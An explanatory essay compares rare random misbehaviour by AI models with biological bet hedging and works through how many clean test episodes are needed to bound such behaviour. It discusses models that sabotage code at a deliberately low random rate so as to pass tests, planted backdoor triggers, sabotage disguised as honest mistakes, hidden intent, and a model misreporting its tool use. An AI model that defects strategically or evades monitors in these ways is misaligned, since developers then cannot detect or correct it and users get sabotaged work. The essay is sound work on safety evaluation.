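# Rare random misbehaviour and biological bet hedging: what behavioural tests of AI can miss

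## What does it mean for a model to misbehave only occasionally?

Developers decide whether an AI model is safe to release largely by running it on a set of tasks, grading the results, and inferring from that sample how it will act once other people use it. This behavioural testing works well for common faults but less well for rare ones. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, may misbehave in only one task out of many thousands, in which case a test of ordinary size will usually contain none of the bad cases.

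Occasional misbehaviour in a model looks similar to what biologists call bet hedging, in which chance determines which form of a trait an organism has. For example, a few seeds of a desert plant stay dormant in a year when most germinate, which can help the plant's lineage survive over many generations. The two fields need shared terms before anyone can say whether a model that misbehaved at random in a tiny share of its tasks would be doing something comparable.

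### The basic terms

Suppose a coding assistant handles 10,000 programming tasks for a company. It writes sound code in 9,999 of them and deliberately inserts a security hole in one. The assistant's work on each task is an *episode*, meaning one self-contained run of a model on a task, in a test or in real use. The *evaluation* consists of the m episodes that testers inspect before release, and the *deployment* consists of the N episodes of real use after release. Inserting the security hole is a *defection*, meaning a deliberate harmful act by a model that could have behaved well. A *clean test* is an evaluation in which testers observe no misbehaviour.

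The example draws on *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a hypothetical company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests, releases it only if the tests reveal no defection, and then uses it 10,000 times. Real deployments exceed their tests by much more than a factor of ten. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

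A *carrier* is a model that has the hidden trait, here a disposition to sabotage code, whether or not it has ever shown that trait. The *expression probability*, p, is the chance that a carrier shows the trait in a given episode. If p is one in 10,000, the assistant will sabotage one task in 10,000 on average, though in any run of 10,000 it may sabotage none, or three. Likewise, a single observed act of sabotage is weak evidence about the value of p.

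A language model can answer the same request differently each time, even though its *weights*, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed during use. The software that runs the model usually builds an answer by drawing one fragment of text after another at random, with the weights determining the odds. Jones and colleagues put one query to a model many times and recorded the share of answers that showed a given behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. For many queries, this probability was above zero but below 1 per cent. A model refused some requests for dangerous information nearly every time, but gave a useful answer if the researchers repeated them often enough. The expression probability p is the average of such probabilities over all the tasks that a carrier meets, and very different patterns can produce the same average.

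The word "deliberate" also needs care when applied to a machine. Kovařík and colleagues assume only that a system behaves *as if* it reasoned strategically, whatever the cause, and make no claim about consciousness or desires. They compare it with weeds that have evolved to resemble a crop. The weeds plan nothing, but they still deceive farmers, who leave them standing. "Defection" has this weaker meaning throughout.

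### Three causes of a rare failure

Most failures are not defections. In the coding example, the company knows only that one of 10,000 programs had a security hole, which could have had at least three different causes.

The first is an accident, in which the model was working towards the right result but made an error. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "mistake" for harm that an AI system causes without knowing it will. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They use "misalignment" for harm that the system causes knowingly and against its developer's intent.

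A second possible cause is a trigger, meaning a feature of the input that few tasks contain and that reliably sets off the bad behaviour. The trigger could be innocent, such as an unusual file format that exposes a bug. A malicious outsider could also plant one by slipping poisoned examples into the training data, a danger that Kovařík and colleagues list for their coding assistant. As a precedent from ordinary software, they cite HP printers that accepted other firms' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them after a later update, with a programmed delay of several months that made the behaviour harder to catch.

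The model may also defect by deliberate random choice. Nothing then distinguishes the task that goes wrong from the rest of the 10,000, because the model in effect decides at random whether to sabotage each one, with a very small chance of doing so. In the simplest version that Kovařík and colleagues consider, a misaligned model defects on each input independently with a fixed probability p, for example 1 per cent. They then let the model choose the p that best serves its aims, which makes p a strategy rather than a fixed property of the model.

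The causes can also combine, as when a model defects on purpose but only after a particular cue. Kept apart, they look like this in an invented assistant that meets 10,000 different tasks once each (the figures are simple arithmetic, not measurements):

| Cause | Chance of failure | Expected failures in 10,000 tasks | Expected failures if the failed task runs another 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
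| Accident | 1 in 10,000 on every task | 1 | 0.1 |
| Trigger | Certain on one task, zero on the rest | 1 | 1,000 |
| Deliberate random choice | 1 in 10,000 on every task | 1 | 0.1 |

The failure count is the same in all three rows. If someone notices the failure, rerunning the task immediately exposes the trigger, but it doesn't help distinguish the accident from the random choice.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers the most obvious candidate for a finer statistical analysis that could do this. The researchers gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts. *Bias* comes from leaning consistently towards a particular wrong result, and *variance* comes from inconsistency between attempts. Total error is the squared bias plus the variance. They interpret failures dominated by bias as signs of a system that consistently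 pursues a wrong goal, and compare failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents. Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The paper concludes that advanced systems on complex tasks will probably fail in inconsistent ways that serve no stable goal.

That may well be right about the failures measured in the paper, but it cannot settle the matter for rare defection, because a model that defected at random would look inconsistent too. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why. If a sound program scores 0, a sabotaged one scores 1, and the model sabotages programs at random with probability p, then the average score is p. The squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to a total error of p. The share of the error due to variance is therefore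 1 − p, or 99.99 per cent when p is one in 10,000. So even if the model had a stable wish to do harm, almost all of its error would be counted as variance if it acted on that wish very rarely and at random.

The remaining evidence is the content of the failure and the written reasoning that many current models produce before they answer, and neither is fully dependable. Kovařík and colleagues warn that a strategic system might prefer misbehaviour that could pass for an honest mistake. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found written reasoning useful for grading misbehaviour but caution that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

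### Why the cause matters

To reduce accidents, Hägele and colleagues tried averaging several attempts at the same question. With OpenAI's o4-mini on a set of difficult science questions, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts averaged, up to 32, but the bias did not change. They add that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because its actions may be impossible to undo. For what they call mistakes, Shah and colleagues instead recommend ordinary safety engineering: making models more capable, not using them where the stakes are extreme, checking actions automatically before they take effect, and releasing models in stages.

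If a particular input triggers the misbehaviour, the hard part is finding that input. Once developers have found it, they can patch the model against it or block it, and the other 9,999 tasks need no attention. Williams and colleagues test a new model on real conversations recorded from an earlier one. This gives them a realistic spread of inputs, but they acknowledge that the method can reveal only the failures that occur on the conversations they sampled.

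Random defection has no particular triggering input that developers could patch. Averaging over several attempts may outvote an occasional bad answer, if the attempts really are independent, but it doesn't change the model's disposition to defect. Developers need to repair the model itself, and until they can, they have to limit the damage it could cause. Research on AI control, which looks for ways to prevent harm even from a misaligned model, takes deliberate and unpredictable defection as its worst case and, in the phrase of Shah and colleagues, treats the system as an "untrusted insider".

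This is an assumption about a possible adversary, not an observation. Developers have reported something different. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in a risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals that would raise the risk of sabotage. In another assessment, Anthropic described a willingness to perform misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, with active concealment in rare cases by earlier versions of the model. Cutting corners to finish a job is a real problem, but it has a visible trigger in the difficulty of the task, whereas sabotage at random intervals would have no such trigger. The worst case is still worth analysing because a model that sabotaged at random would be hard to catch by the usual means, so a lack of sightings is only mild reassurance.

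### Weights, behaviour and populations

In genetics, an organism's *genotype* is its full hereditary information, and its *phenotype* is the set of its observable properties, including behaviour. The phenotype depends on the environment as well as the genes. In the comparison with AI, a model's weights correspond to the genotype, and its behaviour in one episode corresponds to the phenotype.

As in biology, the environment affects how often a behaviour appears. Williams and colleagues tracked what they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, their method predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, a forecast they fixed before looking at the measurements used to test it. The rate in real use was 35.2 per 100,000, or about one conversation in 2,800. The weights were the same in both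 settings, and they attribute the gap mainly to differences between their simulated environment and the live one. An expression probability therefore applies to a model in a particular setting, and one measured in the laboratory may not hold elsewhere.

The analogy between a model's weights and a genotype is inexact in one respect. A seed germinates only once, so one genotype in one body produces one phenotype for that trait, but a single set of weights can run in millions of episodes, many at the same time, and produce a new phenotype in each. Behaviour in one episode also doesn't change the weights unless developers later train on the record of it.

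The distinction matters most for inheritance. Natural selection acts on the traits organisms show, but offspring can also inherit traits their parents carried without showing. Some researchers study AI models in a similar way, using a *population simulation*. The program starts with simplified models, each a short list of traits, and scores them on a test. It then fills the next generation with copies, and models with higher scores tend to leave more of them. It also changes some of the copies' traits at random, much as a developer might retrain an existing model slightly to produce its successor. A model and all its descendants form a *lineage*. After many rounds, the researcher looks at which traits have spread. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026), for example, gives each model a set of beliefs, and each belief has one value for how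 well it scores on the test and another for the good or harm it does in the world. If a carrier doesn't misbehave while the program is scoring it, it tends to leave as many copies as an honest model with the same abilities, and every copy is also a carrier unless a random change removes the trait.

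## Why do some organisms leave a trait to chance?

Natural selection tends to remove traits that reduce how many offspring an organism leaves. Seed dormancy in desert annuals, plants that live for a single season, seems to be an exception. A seed that germinates after good rain can grow into a plant that produces many seeds, while one that stays dormant produces none that year and may die before the next.

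The usual explanation is that a lineage has to survive every year, including the worst ones, so a strategy that does best on average can still fail in the long run. Biologists have developed this idea in detail for seeds and bacteria, with definite predictions about how often the form of a trait that lowers average reproductive success should appear. The theory is much better developed than the evidence that real organisms match those predictions.

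### Why the geometric mean decides

Populations grow by multiplication. A population that triples in one year and shrinks to a third of its size in the next ends up where it started. The geometric mean of the yearly growth factors captures this. It is the nth root of the product of n factors, which here is the square root of 3 × 1/3, or 1. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is about 1.67, which would wrongly suggest growth of 67 per cent a year. A lineage's *geometric mean fitness* is its long-run growth factor per generation.

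Variation lowers the geometric mean. If the yearly factors don't vary too much, the geometric mean is roughly the arithmetic mean minus the variance divided by twice the arithmetic mean. If two lineages have the same average success, the one with steadier results will therefore grow faster. A single year with a factor of zero makes the whole product zero, however good the other years were.

Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, describe the usual definition of bet hedging as a strategy that reduces the variance of fitness even though it also lowers the arithmetic mean. They insist that the mean must fall, because a strategy that raises it needs no special explanation. In one study of frogs, females that spread their eggs over several nests had more offspring on average than other females. Spreading the eggs may also have reduced the risk of losing them all, but ordinary selection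 for more offspring would favour it anyway.

### Cohen's seed model

The standard example of bet hedging is a model of seed dormancy that Dan Cohen published in 1966. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* (Law and Xue, 2023) restates it in a simple form. Each year is good with probability q and bad otherwise, and the seeds have no advance information about which it will be. A fraction g of them germinates. Each germinated seed yields Y new seeds in a good year and none in a bad year, and every germinated plant dies at the end of the year. A dormant seed survives to the next year with probability v.

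The number of seeds therefore changes by a factor of (1 − g)v + gY in a good year and (1 − g)v in a bad one. Over a long period, a share q of the years will be good, so the long-run growth factor is

G = [(1 − g)v + gY]^q × [(1 − g)v]^(1 − q).

To find the best value of g, take the logarithm of G, which turns the product into a sum, and look for the point where a small change in g makes no difference. At that point

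q(Y − v) / [(1 − g)v + gY] = (1 − q) / (1 − g).

The left side is what the lineage gains in good years by germinating slightly more of its seed, and the right side is what it loses in bad years. Solving for g gives the optimal fraction,

g* = (qY − v) / (Y − v).

The formula applies when qY is greater than v, meaning that a germinated seed leaves more seeds on average than a dormant one. Otherwise the best fraction to germinate is zero. As the yield Y becomes very large, the best fraction g* approaches q, the share of good years.

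For a hypothetical plant with q = 0.8, Y = 5 and v = 0.9, the formula gives a g* of about 0.76. The table compares this with other choices, using figures calculated from the formulas above.

| Share germinating | Factor in a good year | Factor in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 99% | 4.96 | 0.009 | 3.97 | 1.40 |
| 76% | 4.00 | 0.22 | 3.24 | 2.24 |
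| 50% | 2.95 | 0.45 | 2.45 | 2.03 |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Full germination has the highest arithmetic mean growth factor, at 4.0 against 3.24 for the optimum, but its long-run growth factor is zero because the first bad year kills the whole lineage. Holding back one seed in 100 raises the long-run factor to 1.40. Holding back more brings smaller gains, and a lineage that holds back too much falls behind. With half its seed dormant, it would be only about 37 per cent as numerous after ten years as a lineage at the optimum.

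The high average for full germination is correct, but it comes entirely from the few lineages that never have a bad year. The chance of ten good years in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. A lineage that germinates all its seeds grows nearly ten-million-fold if it gets those ten years and otherwise goes extinct. Averaged over all possible histories, this comes to about a million descendants per seed. Over a century, the chance of having no bad year falls to about one in five billion.

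The model gives the fraction of seeds that should germinate, but not which ones. When the seeds and soil are identical, nothing distinguishes one seed from another, so the simplest way to produce the right mixture is for each seed to germinate with probability g, independently of the others. This works reliably when there are many seeds. If a plant had only ten seeds and each germinated with probability 0.76, there would be a 6 per cent chance that all of them germinated. With 100 seeds, that chance is about one in a trillion.

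A plant that could foresee the weather would do better still. If all the seeds germinated in good years and none in bad ones, the invented plant's long-run factor would be 5^0.8 × 0.9^0.2, or about 3.55 instead of 2.24. Biologists use the term *plasticity* for changing a trait in response to a cue instead of by chance. The review *Principles of seed banks and the emergence of complexity from dormancy* makes the same distinction for dormancy in general, between organisms that switch regardless of conditions and those that respond to current conditions or anticipate future ones. Law and Xue point out that sensing places its own burden on an organism, and that conditions may change before the organism can complete its response. Chance is therefore most useful where cues are missing, burdensome to sense, or too late to act on.

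### Hedging with and without chance

In *conservative* bet hedging, every individual has the same cautious form, which does tolerably well in all conditions, so the trait isn't left to chance. In *diversified* bet hedging, such as seed dormancy, one genotype produces several forms, each suited to different conditions.

Starrfelt and Kokko compare the two using a hypothetical annual plant in a place where wet and dry years are equally common. One genotype specialises in dry years and another in wet years. A third is a generalist that does equally well in both, and a fourth produces dry-year specialists with probability 0.44 and wet-year specialists otherwise.

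| Genotype | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| Generalist (conservative) | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixture (diversified) | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest arithmetic mean of the four, yet it would displace either specialist over time because its results never vary. The mixture does even better, because its arithmetic mean is higher than the generalist's and some of its offspring suit the weather every year.

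Starrfelt and Kokko show that both kinds of hedging reduce the variance in a genotype's success. That variance is the product of the variance in an individual's success and the correlation in success between individuals with the same genotype. A generalist reduces the individual variance, since no individual does very well or very badly. A mixture reduces the correlation, because a dry year that ruins one sibling suits another. Starrfelt and Kokko regard the two strategies as ends of a continuum, since a genotype can do some of each.

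The correlation also explains why spreading risk sometimes achieves very little. Suppose a mother can lay two eggs in one nest or in separate nests, and each nest floods with probability one half. She expects one surviving offspring either way, but the number varies less with two nests. If nests flood independently, though, good and bad luck already average out across the many mothers in a large population. Starrfelt and Kokko conclude that even a very small reduction in average success could then outweigh the benefit of using two nests. Hedging helps most against dangers that strike a whole generation at once, such as drought.

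The severity of the danger matters too. In the high-yield version of Cohen's model, the share of dormant seeds matches the share of bad years, but such a match depends on the wrong form failing completely, or nearly so. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) notes that earlier work had linked environmental variation to variation in traits for the simplest models, but that a more general rule had been elusive. The match can break down in the wet-and-dry example. A calculation from its figures, which Starrfelt and Kokko do not make in this form, shows that mixing the two specialists helps only if between about 39 and 64 per cent of years are dry. If one year in ten were dry, the best share of dry-year specialists would be zero rather than one in ten, because a wet-year specialist still achieves 0.6 in a dry year and rare droughts do too little damage to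 make mixing worthwhile.

### Bacteria that survive antibiotics

Antibiotics can come close to that extreme. In 1944, Joseph Bigger exposed *Staphylococcus* bacteria to penicillin and found that a few cells survived. *Integrative biology of persister cell formation* (Berkvens, Chauhan and Bruggeman, 2022) recounts that these survivors had not acquired a gene for resistance. Bigger reasoned that they must be genetically identical to the cells that died, because nothing could grow while the penicillin was present, and he named them *persisters*. A persister is a dormant cell in which the processes that the antibiotic attacks have largely stopped. When the drug is gone, persisters can resume growth and rebuild the population. The new population is as vulnerable as the old one, apart from another small fraction of persisters.

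Genetically identical cells can end up in different states because some of their internal circuits have positive feedback. In the circuits Berkvens and colleagues describe, a regulatory molecule promotes its own production once its concentration passes a threshold. The concentration fluctuates at random. Most cells stay below the threshold and keep growing, but a few cross it and settle into the other state. A later fluctuation in the opposite direction can bring them back.

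Persisters slow the population's growth. If a fraction φ of cells is dormant and the rest grow at rate μ, the population grows at (1 − φ)μ. Berkvens and colleagues report that, in a simple model, the fraction that maximises long-term growth equals the chance of a condition that threatens extinction. Cohen's model gives a similar result. The best dormant fraction there is (1 − q) × Y/(Y − v), which approaches the frequency of bad years, 1 − q, as the yield Y rises.

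Under this rule, preparing for a rare lethal condition slows growth very little. If the condition has a one in 10,000 chance of occurring, one cell in 10,000 should be dormant, which lowers the population's growth rate by only 0.01 per cent. The alternative is for every cell to carry some protection. Berkvens and colleagues estimate that this lowers growth in proportion to the share of a cell's protein that goes into stress defence. If the share were 5 per cent, growth would fall by 5 per cent, 500 times as much as with dormant cells. They therefore expect a mixture of cells to be the better strategy nearly always when stress is infrequent. If stress and growth alternate rapidly, selection may instead favour a single type of cell that can both grow and withstand stress.

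Chance probably explains only part of persistence in real bacteria. Patra and Klumpp (2013), in *Population Dynamics of Bacterial Persistence*, cite single-cell observations that persisters were already present before the antibiotic arrived, as bet hedging requires. They add that bacteria sometimes also form persisters in response to their surroundings. Berkvens and colleagues go further and conclude that the most likely general cause is a sudden drop in growth rate, which starvation or the antibiotic itself can produce. To the extent that they are right, persistence is a plastic response to the environment as well as a form of bet hedging.

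The persister fraction of a given strain is also hard to state, because it depends on whether the population is growing. Patra and Klumpp analyse a model from Balaban and colleagues in which normal cells turn into persisters at one rate and persisters turn back at another. While the population is growing, normal cells outgrow the persisters but also replenish them. The ratio of persisters to normal cells then settles at roughly the rate of switching into the persister state divided by the difference in growth rates, and the rate of switching back hardly matters. When growth stops, as in a crowded culture short of food, the ratio depends instead on the balance between the two switching rates.

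The difference can be large. Patra and Klumpp list growth rates for the gut bacterium *E. coli* of about 2 per hour for normal cells and between 0 and 0.2 for persisters. Suppose that normal cells' growth rate is higher by 2 per hour, that they become dormant at a rate of one in 100,000 per hour, and that persisters wake at a rate of 0.02 per hour (the two switching rates are invented). A growing culture would contain about five persisters per million cells. After growth stopped, this would slowly rise to about 500 per million with no change in either switching rate. Experimenters have seen such a 100-fold difference in *E. coli*, according to Patra and Klumpp. A measured persister fraction therefore can't confirm or refute the predicted optimum unless the experimenter also knows how the culture was growing and which of these conditions resembles the one the bacteria evolved in.

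Switching rates are hard to observe because switches are rare and happen inside single cells. Patra and Klumpp derive ways to infer them from whole populations. When a drug is added, the population first shrinks quickly as normal cells die, then more slowly once most of the remaining cells are persisters. The time at which the decline slows depends on how many persisters there were at the start, so it can be used to estimate the rate at which normal cells had been turning into persisters.

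### How often to switch

For organisms that can switch back and forth, the best fraction does not determine the best switching rates, because fast switching in both directions can produce the same mixture as slow switching. Ideally a cell would stay dormant for exactly as long as the danger lasted, since it dies if it wakes too early and misses a period of growth if it wakes too late.

Berkvens and colleagues give a formula, from earlier work by Gáal and colleagues, for an environment that alternates between growth and stress and spends an average time τ in each. The best switching rate is approximately 1/τ + 1/(Δμ τ²), where Δμ is a difference in growth rates between the two conditions. When τ is long, the second term is negligible and cells should switch about as often as the environment does. For example, if conditions last 50 hours and Δμ is 2 per hour, the formula gives 0.0202 switches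 per hour, barely above the environment's own rate of 0.02. With conditions that last only half an hour, the second term is as large as the first and the match is gone. (Both examples are simple arithmetic with invented values.)

The matching rule needs a slow environment in other models too. *Phenotypic switching of populations of cells in a stochastic environment* (Hufton, Lin and Galla, 2017) modelled cells that switch between a normal and a persister state without sensing their surroundings. A mixed population grew fastest when the environment changed slowly, but a population of one type did better when it changed quickly. At intermediate speeds, the best switching rates followed no simple rule. A mixture was more likely to be the best response when the environment changed at random moments than when it changed on a regular schedule.

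Yang, Kocher and Dill (2025), in *Nonequilibrium Theory for Adaptive Systems in Varying Environments*, split long-term growth into two parts. One depends only on how much time the population spends in each state overall, and the other on how closely its state follows the environment. The second part is larger when the environment changes slowly and smaller when one condition is much more common than the other. When the environment changes rapidly, the fitter type has too little time to build up before conditions reverse, so following the changes brings almost no benefit. Tate and Van Cleve (2022), in *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems*, cite theoretical work that finds a similar limit within the life of a single organism, where the advantage of hedging fades if conditions fluctuate too often and specialising in one environment does better.

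A fixed switching rate can also be a poor strategy in a slowly changing environment if bad spells have a typical length. Law and Xue simulated seeds in a climate where bad years came in runs of about five. A seed with a constant chance of germinating each year often does so too early, because that chance does not depend on how long the seed has already waited. When the chance could vary with a seed's age, the population grew faster the more ages the seeds could distinguish, up to roughly the length of a bad spell. A seed's age acts as a crude record of the past, because seeds that germinated at the wrong time left no descendants. When Law and Xue instead drew each year's weather independently, age carried no information and Cohen's constant fraction was again the best choice. Pure chance is therefore optimal only when the organism has no internal or external cue that helps predict what comes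 next.

### How well the evidence fits

Almost any variable trait might be insurance against something, so the theory is easy to apply loosely. By 2011, more than 100 studies covering 16 phyla (broad groups of living things) had proposed plausible cases of bet hedging, but most offered only the weaker kinds of evidence. The weakest is finding a variable trait in an unpredictable environment. The evidence is more convincing if populations in less predictable places also vary more. A stronger test is to measure whether the variation improves long-term growth under changing conditions. The most demanding test is to predict how often each form of the trait should appear and compare the prediction with a measured rate.

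Individual fruit flies differ in how strongly they prefer light to dark. In *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015) combined weather data with a model of how temperature preference affects survival and reproduction, and found that bet hedging could explain such differences. They called the existing empirical evidence scarce, and predicted that flies from places with large seasonal fluctuations should vary more.

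Krams, Krama and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*. They used the offspring of wild flies from Finland, where the weather fluctuates strongly, and from Kenya, where it is more stable. All the flies were raised under the same conditions, and each then made 40 choices between a lit and an unlit corridor. Even identical flies would differ by luck in how often they chose light, just as 40 coin tosses do not always give 20 heads. The researchers therefore compared the spread between flies with the spread they would expect if every fly chose light with the same probability.

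The 255 untreated flies from Finland had about 1.65 times the spread expected by chance, and the 256 from Kenya had about 1.3 times (converted here from the paper's logarithmic scores). Drugs that alter levels of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, also changed the variability. Finnish flies became more alike when fed a substance the body turns into serotonin, and Kenyan flies became more varied when fed one that blocks serotonin production.

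The result is in the direction the theory predicts, and the drug experiments suggest how evolution could adjust the amount of variation. But Finland and Kenya differ in many ways besides how predictable their weather is, and comparing two regions can't separate the effects of those differences. Krams and colleagues also did not measure whether more varied families left more descendants, and they had no numerical prediction from the theory for how varied Finnish flies should be.

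A broader comparison, of seven species of annual killifish, found no link between how much egg development time varies within a species and how much rainfall varies where it lives. These fish live in pools that dry out, and their eggs survive in the soil until the rains return. If the rains are unreliable, eggs that develop at different speeds should be useful insurance. For *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability*, Rowiński, Sowersby and colleagues (2021) collected 2,567 eggs and incubated them at three temperatures. Of these, 614 survived until their eyes had become pigmented, the stage the researchers used to measure development time.

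The species differed considerably in how variable they were, but these differences did not match the differences in rainfall. The estimated slope was 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.56 to 1.13. That interval includes substantial relationships in both the expected and the opposite direction, so the study does not rule out hedging in killifish. Seven species is a small sample for this purpose, and one of them, from Mexico, had far more variable rainfall than the rest. Rowiński and colleagues also kept the eggs in water instead of soil, which may have affected their development. They suggest that other environmental factors may matter, or that the fish may hedge through a different trait, such as whether an egg becomes dormant at all.

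Experiments in which microbes evolve under changing conditions avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter controls the environment. Berkvens and colleagues cite such experiments as consistent with the prediction that switching rates should match the rates at which the environment changes. They are more cautious about their own account of persisters, treating the calculated optimum as a starting hypothesis to compare with real bacteria. They say it is still poorly understood how well the simple model represents the circuits inside the cell.

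Desert annuals provide the best numerical test. In *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* (2019), Cuello, Gremer and colleagues used 30 years of field data on ten species. They adapted a model by Gremer and Venable, making seed yield depend on rainfall instead of taking each year's yield directly from field records. Their model is more realistic than Cohen's because seeds can do moderately well or badly instead of simply succeeding or failing, and because plants compete, so each one produces less seed when many others have germinated.

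When plants compete, the best strategy for one depends on what the others do. Cuello and colleagues therefore looked for the *evolutionarily stable* germination fraction. Once a whole population has this fraction, a rare mutant with any other fraction will decline. They calculated it for each species and compared it with the fraction of seeds that germinated in the field.

The predictions accounted for 69 per cent of the variation between species in the observed fractions. The survival of dormant seeds, which ranged from about 27 to 83 per cent a year, had the largest influence. Species whose dormant seeds survived better germinated a smaller fraction of their seed each year, as Cohen's formula also implies, since g* falls as v rises. Species that did better in dry years germinated a larger fraction.

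The theory explained much of the difference between species, but the germination fractions it predicted were typically too high, so the real plants generally kept more seed dormant than predicted. This is the only case here in which researchers compared predicted and measured rates species by species.

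## How rare must a behaviour be to escape a test?

Botanists can measure a germination fraction directly, because dormant and germinating seeds are both common enough to count. But a tester looking for sabotage that a model commits in one episode out of 10,000 may never see a case. How much the tester can learn depends on the number of episodes, m, the expression probability, p, and the quality of the grading.

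### The chance of a clean test

Suppose that a carrier misbehaves with probability p in each episode, independently of the others, and that the graders never make a mistake. The chance that it behaves well in one episode is 1 − p. Over m episodes these chances multiply, so

P(clean test) = (1 − p)^m.

For small p this is close to e^(−pm), where e is about 2.718, so the chance of a clean test depends almost entirely on pm, the expected number of failures in the test. A carrier that fails once per test on average still passes about 37 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance of a clean test in other cases, calculated from the formula.

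| Expression probability | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

A test of 1,000 episodes will almost certainly expose a model that misbehaves once in 100 episodes, but a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing. The formula also assumes that p is the same in testing as in use, which would be false if a model recognised tests and behaved differently in them.

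Most public safety benchmarks are small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, the model would have a 73.1 per cent chance of giving no harmful answers. Reducing that chance below 5 per cent would take about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight test suites in the review has 2,100. If the harm rate were one in 100, a test would need only 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

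The same formula gives an upper limit on p after a test with no failures in m episodes. Setting (1 − p)^m equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about 3/m, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. A model with a higher rate would have failed the test at least 95 per cent of the time. For the 2,100-prompt suite, the bound is about one in 700.

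The rule is familiar in medicine, where claims that a treatment is safe often rest on the absence of observed complications. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that seeing no events does not show the risk is zero.

Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean episodes. Testing safeguards separately would take far fewer if they failed independently. If a model passed 10,000 episodes and a monitor meant to catch its sabotage passed another 10,000, multiplying the two bounds would then put the joint failure rate below one in 11 million. But the failures may not be independent, because a monitor may well miss exactly the kind of sabotage the model is inclined to attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2020 result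 that does not assume independence. The bound then depends on the total number of tests, here 20,000, and is only about one in 6,700.

### From a clean test to the odds of a hidden trait

The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves, but a developer may also want to know how likely the model is to be a carrier at all. Under these assumptions, an honest model always passes the test cleanly, and a carrier passes cleanly with probability (1 − p)^m. By Bayes' rule, a clean test therefore multiplies the odds that the model is a carrier by (1 − p)^m.

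Suppose testers start with a 10 per cent probability that a model carries a tendency to misbehave at random, and then observe 1,000 clean episodes. If carriers misbehave on average once in 100 episodes, the probability falls to about one in 200,000. If they misbehave once in 10,000, it falls only to 9.1 per cent, and if once in a million, to 9.99 per cent. Halving the odds takes about 0.69/p clean episodes, where p is the chance of misbehaviour per episode, or about 690,000 episodes in the last case.

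In practice testers don't know p, so they average the multiplier over the values they consider possible. If they thought a carrier equally likely to have any of those three rates, 1,000 clean episodes would multiply the odds that the model is a carrier by 0.63. Nearly all of that reduction comes from ruling out the highest rate. A carrier that passes all 1,000 episodes almost certainly has one of the two lower rates.

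### Imperfect grading

Graders miss some harmful episodes. If they flag each one with probability s, the sensitivity, the chance of seeing a failure in any one episode is sp. The chance of a clean test rises to (1 − sp)^m, and the upper bound on p rises to 3/(sm). If graders catch half of all sabotage, the test needs twice as many episodes to support the same claim.

The greater difficulty is that s may be unknown. A model that sabotages one program in 1,000, with graders who catch one case in 100, is caught as often as a model that sabotages one in 100,000 under perfect grading. Running more episodes can't tell the two apart. Testers can plant known acts of sabotage and count how many the graders find, but a model's own sabotage may be harder to spot than the planted kind. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used language models as judges in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output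 Distributions*. They warn that such judges are fallible and that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harm that evades them.

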